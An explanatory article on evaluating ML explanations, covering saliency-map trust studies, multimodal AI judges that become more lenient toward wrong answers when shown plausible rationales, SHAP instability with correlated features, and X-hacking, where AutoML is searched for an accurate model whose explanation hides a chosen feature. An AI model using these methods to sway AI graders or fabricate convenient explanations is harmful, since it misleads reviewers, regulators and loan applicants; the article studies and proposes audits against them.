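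Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for 250 images. For each image, they were told the correct class and picked the map that best described the object, or answered "same". Each image was worth one point, split among the three answers according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08, and "same" 84.23. Chattopadhyay and colleagues took this as evidence that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the underlying model.

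But every map explained the same network, VGG-16. If Grad-CAM++ made people trust the network more, their trust was either too low before or too high afterwards, and we can't tell which from the votes. The researchers also chose the five classes that the network recognised best, where a map centred on the object is most likely to be right.

Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) used the same design in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*. They trained a network to list the LEGO bricks visible in a photograph. Ten participants each made ten choices between a LIME explanation and a Grad-CAM map, picking the one that made them trust the system more. They chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time. The researchers hid the network's predictions so that correct answers would not influence these choices, which also meant that participants could not know whether the network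 deserved trust.

There is some reason to doubt the network. Its yes-or-no answers for individual brick types were 84.7% accurate. Each photograph showed at most 10 of the 85 types, so a network that always answered "absent" would have been right at least 88% of the time. But Cian and colleagues had trained it to treat a missed brick as 22 times worse than a false report, which lowers this kind of accuracy. They also noted that it often had trouble telling bricks apart, but neither this nor its accuracy could affect the vote.

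People's preference between two saliency maps cannot measure faithfulness, because they see only the image and the maps, not what the network computes. If the network were replaced with another that produced the same two maps, the votes would be identical, even though the maps might not be faithful to the new network. With guided backpropagation, such a replacement is easy to find, because a network with random weights often produces the same maps.

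Voters can even favour the less faithful map. If a network identifies wolves by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow, but people asked "which best describes the object?" would choose a map from a program that only traces the animal. To learn about faithfulness from trust ratings, researchers have to vary the model and check whether trust falls for the bad one, as the 2022 study did with its normal and spurious classifiers.

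Chattopadhyay and colleagues also ran a test that involved the network. They used each map to dim the parts of the image it marked as unimportant, ran the network on the result and measured how much confidence the network lost. The average loss was 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. This is better evidence than the votes, because a different network would have given different numbers. But the test can favor maps that cover more of the image, since they leave more of it intact, and Grad-CAM++ was designed to cover more.

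### AI judges and plausible explanations

Evaluating explanations with people is slow, and developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' output. In October 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested 14 such judges, all able to read images, in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. The explanations were short written arguments for an answer, not heat maps.

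The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often get wrong. Each question came with one proposed answer, and 96 of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied only the explanation given with each image, question and answer. A judge saw either no explanation, a plain justification, a step-by-step rationale or an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques. It then rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

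| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw a plain justification (by 12.7 percentage points) or a step-by-step rationale (by 13.8). The persuasion techniques added nothing on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, so accuracy alone would not show most of the change.

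Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right from wrong answers from the general readiness to accept. With z as the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R_w and R_c as the rejection rates for wrong and correct answers:

- discriminability d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_c)
- criterion c = ½[z(R_w) + z(R_c)], where a lower value means a readier "yes".

With the average rates in these formulas, a plain justification lowers c from about −0.46 to −0.84 and raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61. When both measures were calculated for each judge and then averaged, c fell by 0.39 and the change in d′ was indistinguishable from zero. The explanations made the judges more lenient, with no clear change in how well they judged.

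The effect depended on what the explanation said, since empty text in the style of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter and a rationale borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. The eight open-source models accounted for most of the average effect, with drops of about 20 points. The commercial judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting and may do better with more time to reason, but asking six open-source judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

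To test whether the judges were using the picture or only reading the text, Cai and colleagues gave 11 of them a blank image in place of the real one, with and without explanations. Discriminability fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. The judges had therefore been using the picture, yet plausible arguments still made them more lenient. Ignorance does not fully explain this leniency, because persuasive explanations lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% even on 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time.

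In one variation, similar to a saliency map, the researchers used a separate set of everyday scenes and drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer, whether or not the answer was right. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when shown no explanation, 57.5% when shown a plain justification, and 50.3% when shown the justification and the box. The box only showed where the named object was, so it gave no evidence that the answer was right.

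A developer who picks models by such verdicts will tend to favour the ones that argue well for their wrong answers. Telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by an average of 25%, compared with showing them persuasive explanations without that instruction, but the results varied widely. Gemma 3-12B gained 22.7 points and InternVL3.5-8B lost one, so developers need to test any such fix on the judge they plan to use.

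## Correlated features: why equally accurate models give different explanations

The credit models in the opening example reached similar accuracy while relying on different features, which can easily happen when features are correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one and make nearly the same predictions, but its explanation will differ depending on which one it uses.

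### Two copies of one feature

Take a model with two features and a weight w:

f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, as when a table stores an applicant's income in two columns. Then f(x) = x₁ for every w, so all these models make identical predictions, and testing them on real applicants cannot reveal a difference.

Their SHAP values differ, though. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The two values here are therefore w(x₁ − mean) and (1 − w)(x₂ − mean). For an applicant 2 units above the mean, the model with w = 0.9 gives 1.8 to the first column and 0.2 to the second. The model with w = 0.1 gives 0.2 and 1.8. With w = 1.5 the values are 3 and −1, so the second column appears to lower the prediction, although it holds the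 same number as the first.

Each explanation is faithful to its own model. Moving x₁ back to its mean while leaving x₂ unchanged lowers the prediction by 1.8 in the first model and by 0.2 in the second. But no real applicant has different values in the two columns, so the data cannot be used to choose between the explanations.

### Nearly identical features

Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated features behave much the same way. Changing w from 0.9 to 0.1 changes each prediction by 0.8(x₁ − x₂). If both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10. The mean squared change is therefore 0.64 × 0.10 = 0.064, compared with a variance of about 0.99 in the predictions. Yet for an applicant 2 units above the mean on both features, the SHAP values still swap.

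To compare accuracy, suppose the true outcome is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus noise with variance 1. The last two columns use the same shuffling measure as the credit table.

| w | SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ | Mean squared error | Rise from shuffling x₁ | Rise from shuffling x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.016 | 156% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.000 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.016 | 2% | 156% |

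If the analyst accepts any model of this form within 0.016 of the best error, the Rashomon set contains every w from 0.1 to 0.9. An error difference of 1.6% is easy to miss in a modest test set, and the models with w = 0.1 and w = 0.9 are equally accurate.

Another version of SHAP removes most of the disagreement. The values above are what Chen and colleagues call interventional. When this version leaves a feature out, it fills in values without regard to the other features. The observational version infers the missing feature from the known ones. With exact copies, either column is enough to determine the whole prediction, so each gets a value of 1, whatever w is.

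However, observational SHAP can credit features that the model ignores. With w = 1, the model ignores the second column, but that column still gets half the credit. Chen and colleagues saw this in real data when they trained a model without body mass index to predict death within five years. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with features the model did use.

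Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the question. With a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the one SHAP ranked highest. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the observational one, so it is the better guide for an applicant who wants to change the decision. In a simulated search among 1,000 candidate genes for the 40 that affect a drug response, they found more of the 40 with the observational ranking.

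Even in the observational version, changing w can reverse the ranking of the two features, although their values barely change. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the applicant's values are 1.04 and 0.96 when w = 0.9, and 0.96 and 1.04 when w = 0.1.

### How training settles on one feature

The training process determines w. In gradient boosting, the method used for the boosted trees in the credit example, each new tree fits the errors left by earlier trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this favours whichever correlated feature the first trees happen to use. An early split on feature A removes part of the signal that A and B share. A then fits the remaining errors slightly better than B does, so importance builds up on A over thousands of trees.

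They tested this on simulated data with ten groups of five features and a correlation of 0.9 within each group. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from repeated runs. A single sequence of about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and the common practice of tuning 30 models and keeping the best scored 0.958. Averaging the SHAP values of 30 models that differed only in their random seeds scored 0.977. These gaps were small because the groups differed in true importance, which kept much of the ranking the same across runs. On a real breast cancer dataset, keeping the best model scored only 0.376.

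A bigger model therefore does not cure the problem, at least if it consists of one long sequence of trees.

### The impossibility theorem

In a second paper, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
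- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

("Complete" has another meaning in work on SHAP, where it says that the attributions add up to the prediction's departure from the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) uses it that way in a different result, about how little such attributions can reveal of a single model's behaviour.)

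The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one possible model gives j the larger attribution and another gives k the larger attribution. In the two-feature example, the models with w = 0.9 and w = 0.1 are such a pair. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model. But a faithful ranking must put k above j for the model that gives k the larger attribution, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

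The result follows almost entirely from the assumption, as Caraker and colleagues nearly concede in an appendix. As the definitions are worded, completeness isn't needed, because faithfulness already requires a ranking to order two features whenever their attributions differ. A stable ranking that reports a tie is therefore unfaithful too. Reporting a tie avoids unfaithfulness only if "unfaithful" means putting two features in the opposite order from the model's attributions. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker meaning when they later count a ranking's errors.

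What matters in practice is when models really do disagree about the order. If two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, anyone can take a model and swap their roles. The new model has the same expected error and the opposite attributions. A training procedure with no built-in preference produces both orders equally often, so the ranking is a coin flip. If one feature matters more, the order reverses in a share of models of roughly

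Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the average gap between the two attributions, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models, and Φ is the normal distribution function. A gap equal to σ gives 16%, and a gap twice as large gives 2%.

Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The core result assumes only that models disagree. Their formula for how unevenly boosted trees divide importance between two correlated features needs nine axioms, including exact counts of how often the trees split on each feature. Lean can check that the formula follows from these axioms, but not that real boosted trees obey them. According to the formula, the first feature used gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of its partner, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, that is about 10 times, but the ratio of split counts they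 measured was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on the depth of the trees.

### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues tested how common the problem is by training 20 boosted-tree models, each with a different seed, on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which of the two ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

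Caraker and colleagues treat 68% as a lower bound because a sample of 20 models often misses a mildly unstable pair. A pair that reverses in exactly 10% of models, the borderline rate, crosses the threshold only 32% of the time. But a sample this small can also overstate instability. A pair that reverses in 5% of models crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time by chance, and a dataset with 30 independent pairs of that kind would have a 90% chance of counting as unstable. A dataset needs only one pair over the threshold to count as unstable, so the figure does not mean that 68% of datasets have unreliable rankings overall.

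The problem is most severe in the breast cancer data. The dataset has 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 samples, and several of the measurements describe nearly the same thing. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on it and, for comparison, 25 on simulated credit data.

| Data | Features | Correlation | How often the order flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
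| Breast cancer | Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Breast cancer | Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Breast cancer | Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Breast cancer | Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Simulated credit | Income, debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated credit | Income, credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

According to Caraker and colleagues, published studies have reported the order of the first four pairs as if it were stable. They do not name the studies, so this is a warning about such rankings rather than a replication of any particular one. The warning is still serious, because a researcher who finds that perimeter matters more than area in one model has close to an even chance of finding the opposite in the next.

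Part of the instability came from the data rather than the models, because each seed also changed the split between training and test sets. With the split changing, 162 of 435 pairs were unstable. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the split, the number fell to 102.

The seed matters only if training uses it. When every tree used all the rows and features, all 50 seeds gave the same ranking. A lender with those settings could retrain many times, see no change and wrongly conclude that the ranking is robust. Training on different 80% samples of the rows made 45 pairs unstable even with the seed fixed.

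*The Attribution Impossibility* opens with a credit example that the simulated data do not support. In the example, retraining makes income the top driver about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half, but in the data their order flipped only 8% of the time at a correlation of 0.99. A better example is another simulation, of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of pay, such as salary, bonus and overtime. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used. American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, so the choice of model could change what many of them are told.

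On 32,581 real loans from the online lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs of features had an unstable ranking. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much. Correlation therefore makes a ranking unreliable only when the features are also similarly important.

### Averaging explanations over many models

If each training run picks a feature partly by luck, averaging over many runs should cancel the luck. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The full procedure in the first-mover paper has five steps:

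1. Train 200 models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree see only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best.
3. From these, choose up to 30 that differ most in the features they use.
4. Compute each model's SHAP values on data that played no part in training or selection, and average them.
5. Check how much each feature's SHAP values vary across the models.

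Most of this procedure is unnecessary for stability. In the simulations, retraining one model with 30 different seeds worked just as well, because stability depended on the models being independent.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging at least 25 models. Averaging M models reduces the standard deviation of the gap in importance between two features from σ to σ/√M. If the true gap is Δ, keeping the chance of a reversed order at 5% takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models. Twenty-five are enough if Δ is at least a third of σ. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ is only 0.15σ, so about 120 models are needed. With 25, the order of these two features still flipped 29.8% of the time.

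When features are interchangeable, their averages approach a tie. In the two-feature example, averaging the models with w = 0.9 and w = 0.1 gives each feature 1.0. Real averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues use a significance test on the gap. Reporting a tie is still more honest than ranking the features arbitrarily, although the tie may only mean that the analyst trained too few models to detect a small difference.

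A more basic objection is that the average may describe no model that anyone uses. If a lender uses the w = 0.9 model to refuse an applicant and reports that both features counted equally, the report is false for the model that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues accept that a single model's uneven attributions are legitimate. When someone needs to debug a deployed model, they recommend showing its attributions next to the average, with a warning. In their simulations, DASH scored as more accurate than a single model, but they had defined the correct answer as equal credit within each group, which is what DASH aims to produce.

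A lender could avoid the conflict by deploying a model that averages the predictions of all 25 models. SHAP values are linear in the model, so averaging the 25 models' SHAP values gives the SHAP values of the averaged model, provided the signs are kept and every calculation uses the same background data. The explanation is then both stable and faithful, but the lender has to run 25 models. Caraker and colleagues argue against explaining one large ensemble, an approach they attribute to Paillard and colleagues, because a single boosted model with 2,000 trees scored only 0.956 for stability. But those trees were trained in sequence, so the result is not evidence against averaging independently trained models.

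### The range over all good models

An average can hide the fact that good models disagree. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the whole range. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

MR(f) = error with the feature scrambled ÷ error with the feature intact

so 1 means no reliance and 2 means the error doubles. They then find the lowest and highest reliance among all models in the Rashomon set. In the two-feature example, the range for each feature runs from 1.02 to 2.56.

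*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) explains that every good model needs the feature if the lowest value in such a range is high, and that no good model relies on it much if the highest value is low. A range from 1.02 to 2.56 supports neither claim, so a lender with these data should not call x₁ important or unimportant.

Separate importance ranges for x₁ and x₂ don't show how the features trade off, so they can't rule out a good model that ignores both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) therefore represents each good model as a point whose coordinates are the importance of each feature. In the example, the points run from (2.56, 1.02) through (1.5, 1.5) to (1.02, 2.56), which shows that a model can neglect one feature only by relying on the other. Scrambling both features at once raises the error by 192% to 195% for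 every model in the set. It is therefore safe to say that the pair matters a great deal, even though neither feature's own importance is settled.

Fisher and colleagues also define a stricter measure, which scrambles only the information in a feature that the other features do not contain. In their example, age and wealth are predictors of promotion, and an analyst may want to know what wealth adds once age is known. This measure usually gives a range that is narrower and closer to 1, but it is harder to estimate because few people in a dataset match on all the other features.

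The range can also support a claim about a model that only its company can inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to estimate the risk of reoffending. They examined models that predicted the score well from public records, and concluded that race, sex and features standing in for them were probably not its main factors. The conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of those models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did.

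Ranges have practical limits too. They depend on the error margin and on the types of models the analyst includes, and Fisher and colleagues had no way to compute them exactly for neural networks. Averaging SHAP values over retrained models is much easier.

An average over seeds describes what training usually produces, while a range also includes models that ordinary training might never produce. This difference matters if someone deliberately searches for a convenient explanation. An analyst who wants x₁ to look unimportant can choose w = 0.1, which raises the error by just 0.016, and only the range would show that such a model exists.

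## X-hacking: automated search for a model with the wanted explanation

Software can train many models until one makes a chosen feature look unimportant, even though real models have no single weight to adjust like w in the two-feature example. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, tries combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, and keeps the ones that predict best. Sharma and colleagues define X-hacking as searching for an accurate model whose explanation supports a conclusion the analyst already wanted, and they used AutoML to test how easily an analyst could do this. For example, a drug company might want a model in which its drug is unrelated to side effects, or an organisation might want to claim that its decisions were not biased against a protected group.

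### Defensible models

Sharma and colleagues call an analysis decision defensible if the analyst could justify it in peer review. The justification might be that the model predicts better than a baseline, or that others in the field work the same way. A computer can easily check only the first, so in the experiments a model is defensible if it is at least as accurate as the baseline.

Suppose a search returns 40 models, and 25 of them are at least as accurate as the baseline. Those 25 are the Rashomon set, in a looser sense than usual, because the usual definition measures the distance from the best model. Suppose also that the analyst wants age to look unimportant, and that 5 of the 25 rank it below third place. Those 5 are the confirmatory Rashomon set:

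{m : accuracy(m) ≥ b} ∩ {m : rank of the feature in m > 3}

where b is the baseline's accuracy. The analyst needs only one model from this set.

An analyst can find a model with the wanted explanation by running an ordinary AutoML search, which optimizes only for accuracy, and then looking through the explanations of the resulting models. The analyst can also run a directed search, which optimizes for both accuracy and the wanted explanation. This usually produces a range of models, each of which could improve on one goal only by getting worse on the other, and the analyst picks from those.

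### An ordinary search on 23 datasets

The first experiment used 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and between 4 and 1,776 features. The baseline was a random forest with its default settings. The AutoML package auto-sklearn then ran for an hour on each dataset, with a limit of 100 seconds per model.

Sharma and colleagues had no conclusion of their own to promote, so they targeted whichever feature the baseline ranked first. They ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value over 100 test rows and counted how many of the more accurate models ranked the target below third.

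In about a third of the datasets, the search found no model that was more accurate and also displaced the feature. In about another third, almost every more accurate model displaced it.

Both of these groups leave less room for X-hacking than the remaining datasets, where the good models are divided over whether the feature ranks first. If no good model displaces the feature, the analyst cannot get the wanted result. If nearly all of them do, an analyst who reports a different top feature is reporting what most good models show. On those datasets, an analyst could mislead readers by keeping the baseline random forest, whose ranking few good models share.

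A SHAP value also has a direction, which an analyst may care about more than rank. For a dataset on heart disease, the researchers plotted each patient's SHAP value for height against the patient's actual height and fitted a straight line. An upward slope means that the model treats greater height as raising the risk. The baseline and some other models showed a positive slope or none, but several models that were more accurate than the baseline showed a negative one. An analyst could publish one of these as evidence that height protects against heart disease and leave out the models that disagree. The importance of the top three features barely changed from model to model on these data, so checking only the rankings would have revealed little of this disagreement.

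### The directed search

For the directed search, Sharma and colleagues targeted the four features that the baseline ranked highest in each dataset, 92 features in all. The software searched for models with both higher accuracy and a lower average absolute SHAP value for the target feature.

| | Ordinary search | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Accuracy | Accuracy and low importance for one feature |
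| Running time | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Time limit per model | 100 seconds | 1 hour |
| Processors, at most | 192 | 292 |

For 20 of the 92 features, the search found no defensible model, which the researchers define as one that matches the baseline's accuracy. They concluded that these features are robust to X-hacking, but that is generous, because the search failed on accuracy before the explanation mattered. A better search might find a model that matches the baseline and also gives the wanted explanation.

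On 15 of the 23 datasets, the directed search found a defensible model within an hour in which the baseline's top feature was no longer among the top three. The fastest success took 3 seconds, on breast cancer data, and the slowest took 55 minutes, on German credit data. The median was 47 seconds. On the heart-disease data, the search displaced the top feature in 24 seconds, although the stable importance of the leading features had suggested that this would be hard.

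Sharma and colleagues describe the directed search as about ten times faster than the ordinary search, but they compare the time the directed search took to find its first success with the full hour that the ordinary search ran. The ordinary search may have trained a suitable model in its first minute without anyone checking until the hour was up. The directed search could also use more processors. When it succeeded after 3 or 5 seconds, it had almost no earlier results to learn from, so its success was probably luck. The times are good evidence that X-hacking can be quick, but weak evidence that it needs special software.

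### The threefold speed-up

According to the abstract, Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, speeds up X-hacking "3-fold" on average compared with random sampling, for features susceptible to it.

The figure appears to be the ratio of two average leads. For most features, Bayesian optimisation took 3 hours less than random sampling to reach the lowest importance that random sampling found. For the others, random sampling took nearly 55 minutes less than Bayesian optimisation to reach the lowest importance that Bayesian optimisation found. The first lead is 3.3 times as long as the second.

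But a ratio between two leads is not a ratio between two speeds. If random sampling takes t hours and Bayesian optimisation gets there 3 hours sooner, the speed-up is

t / (t − 3)

A 3-hour lead could be a modest improvement or a large one, depending on how long the slower method took. The speed-up is 1.33 if that method took 12 hours, and 3 if it took 4.5 hours. The 55-minute figure does not help settle this because it comes from different features. The results support the weaker claim that Bayesian optimisation was usually faster.

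Little depends on the exact figure. An analyst who can wait overnight does not need the faster method, and random sampling sometimes won anyway.

### A weak baseline and noisy SHAP values

An untuned random forest can be easy to beat. Suppose it gets 72% of cases right and the best available model gets 76%. The search can then choose a model with the wanted explanation that is almost four points less accurate than the best one, and that model still counts as defensible. But the analyst would find it hard to explain to a reviewer why they had not used the best model.

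A model can also beat the baseline by a tiny margin. All the comparisons used one random seed and one split of each dataset, with a fifth of the rows for testing. A dataset of 1,000 rows leaves 200 for testing, so one extra correct answer is enough to make a model "more accurate". With many candidates, some will beat the baseline by luck. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) notes that repeated analysis of the same data can lead to overfitting even when no single step looks unsound.

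The SHAP values are uncertain too. Exact values take too long to compute for most models, so the software estimates them. The software estimates what a model would predict without a feature by filling in values from a small sample of other rows, called the background. Sharma and colleagues used 50 background rows, and a different 50 would have given somewhat different SHAP values for the same model.

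Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations change when they are recomputed. They explained the same predictions of the same models five times, using 100 background rows each time. For one kind of neural network trained on a large set of borrowers' records, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The top feature was much steadier on German credit data and diabetes data, where the usual one came first in 96% to 97% of runs. Versions of both datasets also appear in the X-hacking experiments.

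These figures describe explanations of single predictions. The X-hacking experiments averaged over 100 rows, which cancels much of the noise. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, found very similar average importances and rankings with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows. *φ-Table* (2025) varied the number of explained rows instead and found that rankings were stable even with small samples. Noise is therefore unlikely to push any one model's top feature below third place.

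But a search gives unlikely errors many chances to occur. If noise alone caused such a drop in 2% of models, and the errors were independent, a search through 100 accurate models would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. The simplest check is to repeat the SHAP calculation for the chosen model with fresh background rows. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes more formal methods, which use sampling to identify the K most important features with a chosen error rate.

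Neither problem undermines the central finding, because correlated features can give good models different explanations even when the accuracies and SHAP values are exact. But the success rates and times would probably be less striking with a tuned baseline and more careful estimates.

### What makes a dataset vulnerable

Sharma and colleagues trace vulnerability to redundancy, which means that several features carry the same information. They tested this on simulated data in which a hidden quantity f₀, spread evenly between 0 and 5, determines two features apart from some noise:

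- f₁ = 10f₀ + noise
- f₂ = 20f₀ + noise
- outcome = 3f₁ + 4f₂ + a very small amount of noise

Without noise, the two features are as interchangeable as the duplicate income columns. In the simulation, shifting importance from one feature to the other reduced accuracy slightly when there was a little noise and much more when there was a lot.

If the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the best linear model that ignores f₂ leaves 0.3% of the outcome's variance unexplained. If the standard deviation is 10, it leaves 21%. An analyst could hide the role of f₂ in the first dataset without anyone noticing a loss of accuracy, but not in the second.

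In another simulation, the researchers could reverse the SHAP trend of a feature whose information was also present in other variables, but not of a feature without such duplicates. They conclude that if all features are independent, nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing accuracy. But an X-hacker only needs accuracy to stay above the baseline, so a weak baseline leaves some room for manipulation even when all features are independent.

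Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, dealt with the baseline problem by comparing models with the best one instead. They ran two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets and kept the models whose scores were within a fixed margin of each package's best, from 1% to 25%. They then calculated how open each set of models was to X-hacking:

XHack = 1 − the largest share of good models that have the same feature in their top k

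For example, if 90% of the good models have income among their top three features, and no other feature makes the top three more often, the score is 0.1. With a narrow margin, AutoGluon's scores were close to 0 on most datasets, while H2O's were clearly higher and varied more. Woźnica and colleagues conclude that H2O users face a much higher risk.

The score doesn't reliably show how much a determined analyst could manipulate explanations, because it depends only on the feature that the models agree about most. Suppose every good model has income in its top three features, but only half have age there. The score would be 0, which according to Woźnica and colleagues rules out manipulation, yet a lender who wanted to keep age out of the top three could still choose from half the models. It would be more useful to report the share of good models that have each feature in their top three, for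 every feature that someone might want to hide or promote.

The score also cannot reach its supposed maximum of 1. Every model has k features in its top k, so with p features the average share is k/p and the largest share is at least that. With ten features and k = 3, the largest share is at least 0.3, so the score cannot exceed 0.7.

Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison between the packages. Memory problems forced them to limit H2O to 20 models, and they did not measure importance the same way for every model. H2O's neural networks, for instance, got importance scores based on their weights, while most of its other models got scores based on shuffling. Two models can disagree for that reason alone, so the difference in measurement may explain part of H2O's higher score.

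### Explanation histograms

Readers of a published explanation see one model and cannot tell how many others the analyst discarded. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with access to the raw data could run a new AutoML search, calculate the same explanation for every good model, and plot a histogram of the values. A published value far out in a tail, or outside the histogram, is consistent with X-hacking. For the heart-disease data, such a histogram shows the slope for height across the accurate models.

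An auditor who relies on a histogram will miss many searches. In the earlier example, 10% of good models ranked age low, so a search through 20 models had an 88% chance of finding one. An auditor who questions only the most extreme 5% of results would let that model pass. The same auditor would also question, on average, one in twenty honest analysts who trained a single model at random.

In a summary for lay readers, Sharma and colleagues describe the test as a check on whether an explanation seems unusually far-fetched compared with reasonable alternatives. That description is more accurate, because the test measures how unrepresentative an explanation is, regardless of whether its author searched for it.

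The auditor also has to decide which models belong in the histogram. If a package trains many versions of the same algorithm, their similar explanations fall in one bar and can make any other result look extreme. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of how people explore alternative analyses, points out that no set of alternatives is the "correct" one and warns that sets built by AI could make p-hacking easier by giving researchers many results to choose from. An auditor with an opinion about the original work could similarly choose models that make that work look typical or extreme.

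One protection is to fix the alternatives before seeing any results, a form of pre-registration. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) shows that this is possible on a large scale. AI agents reproduced the main estimate of each of 324 finance papers, then ran a grid of alternative analyses and counted how many supported the direction of the paper's claim. The agents had to fix the grid before estimating any alternative. Those that rebuilt the data could not look at the relationship under study, and no agent could read published criticism of the paper. An audit of explanations could follow the same rules, although the estimates in this study were not SHAP values.

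Researchers could also publish the histogram themselves. DFKI, the German AI research centre where most of the X-hacking team works, recommends this in a press release about the work, *ICML 2025* (2025). It also asks researchers to document the full range of models, data preparation and accuracy measures they searched. This documentation would help readers judge honest work and help analysts notice their own careless X-hacking. It would do less against dishonest analysts, who can describe a smaller search than the one they ran.

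Even a perfect test of faithfulness can miss X-hacking, because an X-hacked explanation can be faithful to the chosen model. Such tests are meant to detect false explanations. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report that their test, AXE, detects every case in which someone switches to a model with identical predictions that misleads the explanation method into giving a false account.

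### Comparing pipelines

Sharma and colleagues also suggest examining the pipeline, the sequence of steps from raw data to finished model. A reviewer could compare the analyst's code with the description in the paper, or with common practice in the field.

A computer can make this comparison if it represents each pipeline as a graph, with steps as nodes and arrows showing their order. The distance between two pipelines is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. Suppose one analyst fills in missing values, rescales the features and trains a random forest, while another deletes incomplete rows but otherwise does the same. Their pipelines are close because they differ in only one step. A pipeline with several unusual steps would be further from both, and a reviewer might ask the analyst to explain it.

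Software has to extract each pipeline's steps from code or prose before it can compare them, which Sharma and colleagues note is difficult. They add that published pipelines may not represent best practice, so differing from them does not show that anything is wrong.

A deeper problem with comparing pipelines is that small changes to a pipeline can greatly change an explanation. In the breast cancer data discussed earlier, changing only the random seed reversed the order of closely related features, even though every step stayed the same. An X-hacker who uses standard steps will therefore look ordinary in a pipeline comparison. The method is better suited to catching mismatches between the code and the paper.

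### How common is it?

Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of X-hacking in practice, but they argue that AutoML and explanation methods provide the means, motive and opportunity for it. Their experiments establish the means and opportunity, at least on many ordinary datasets, but not how many people X-hack.

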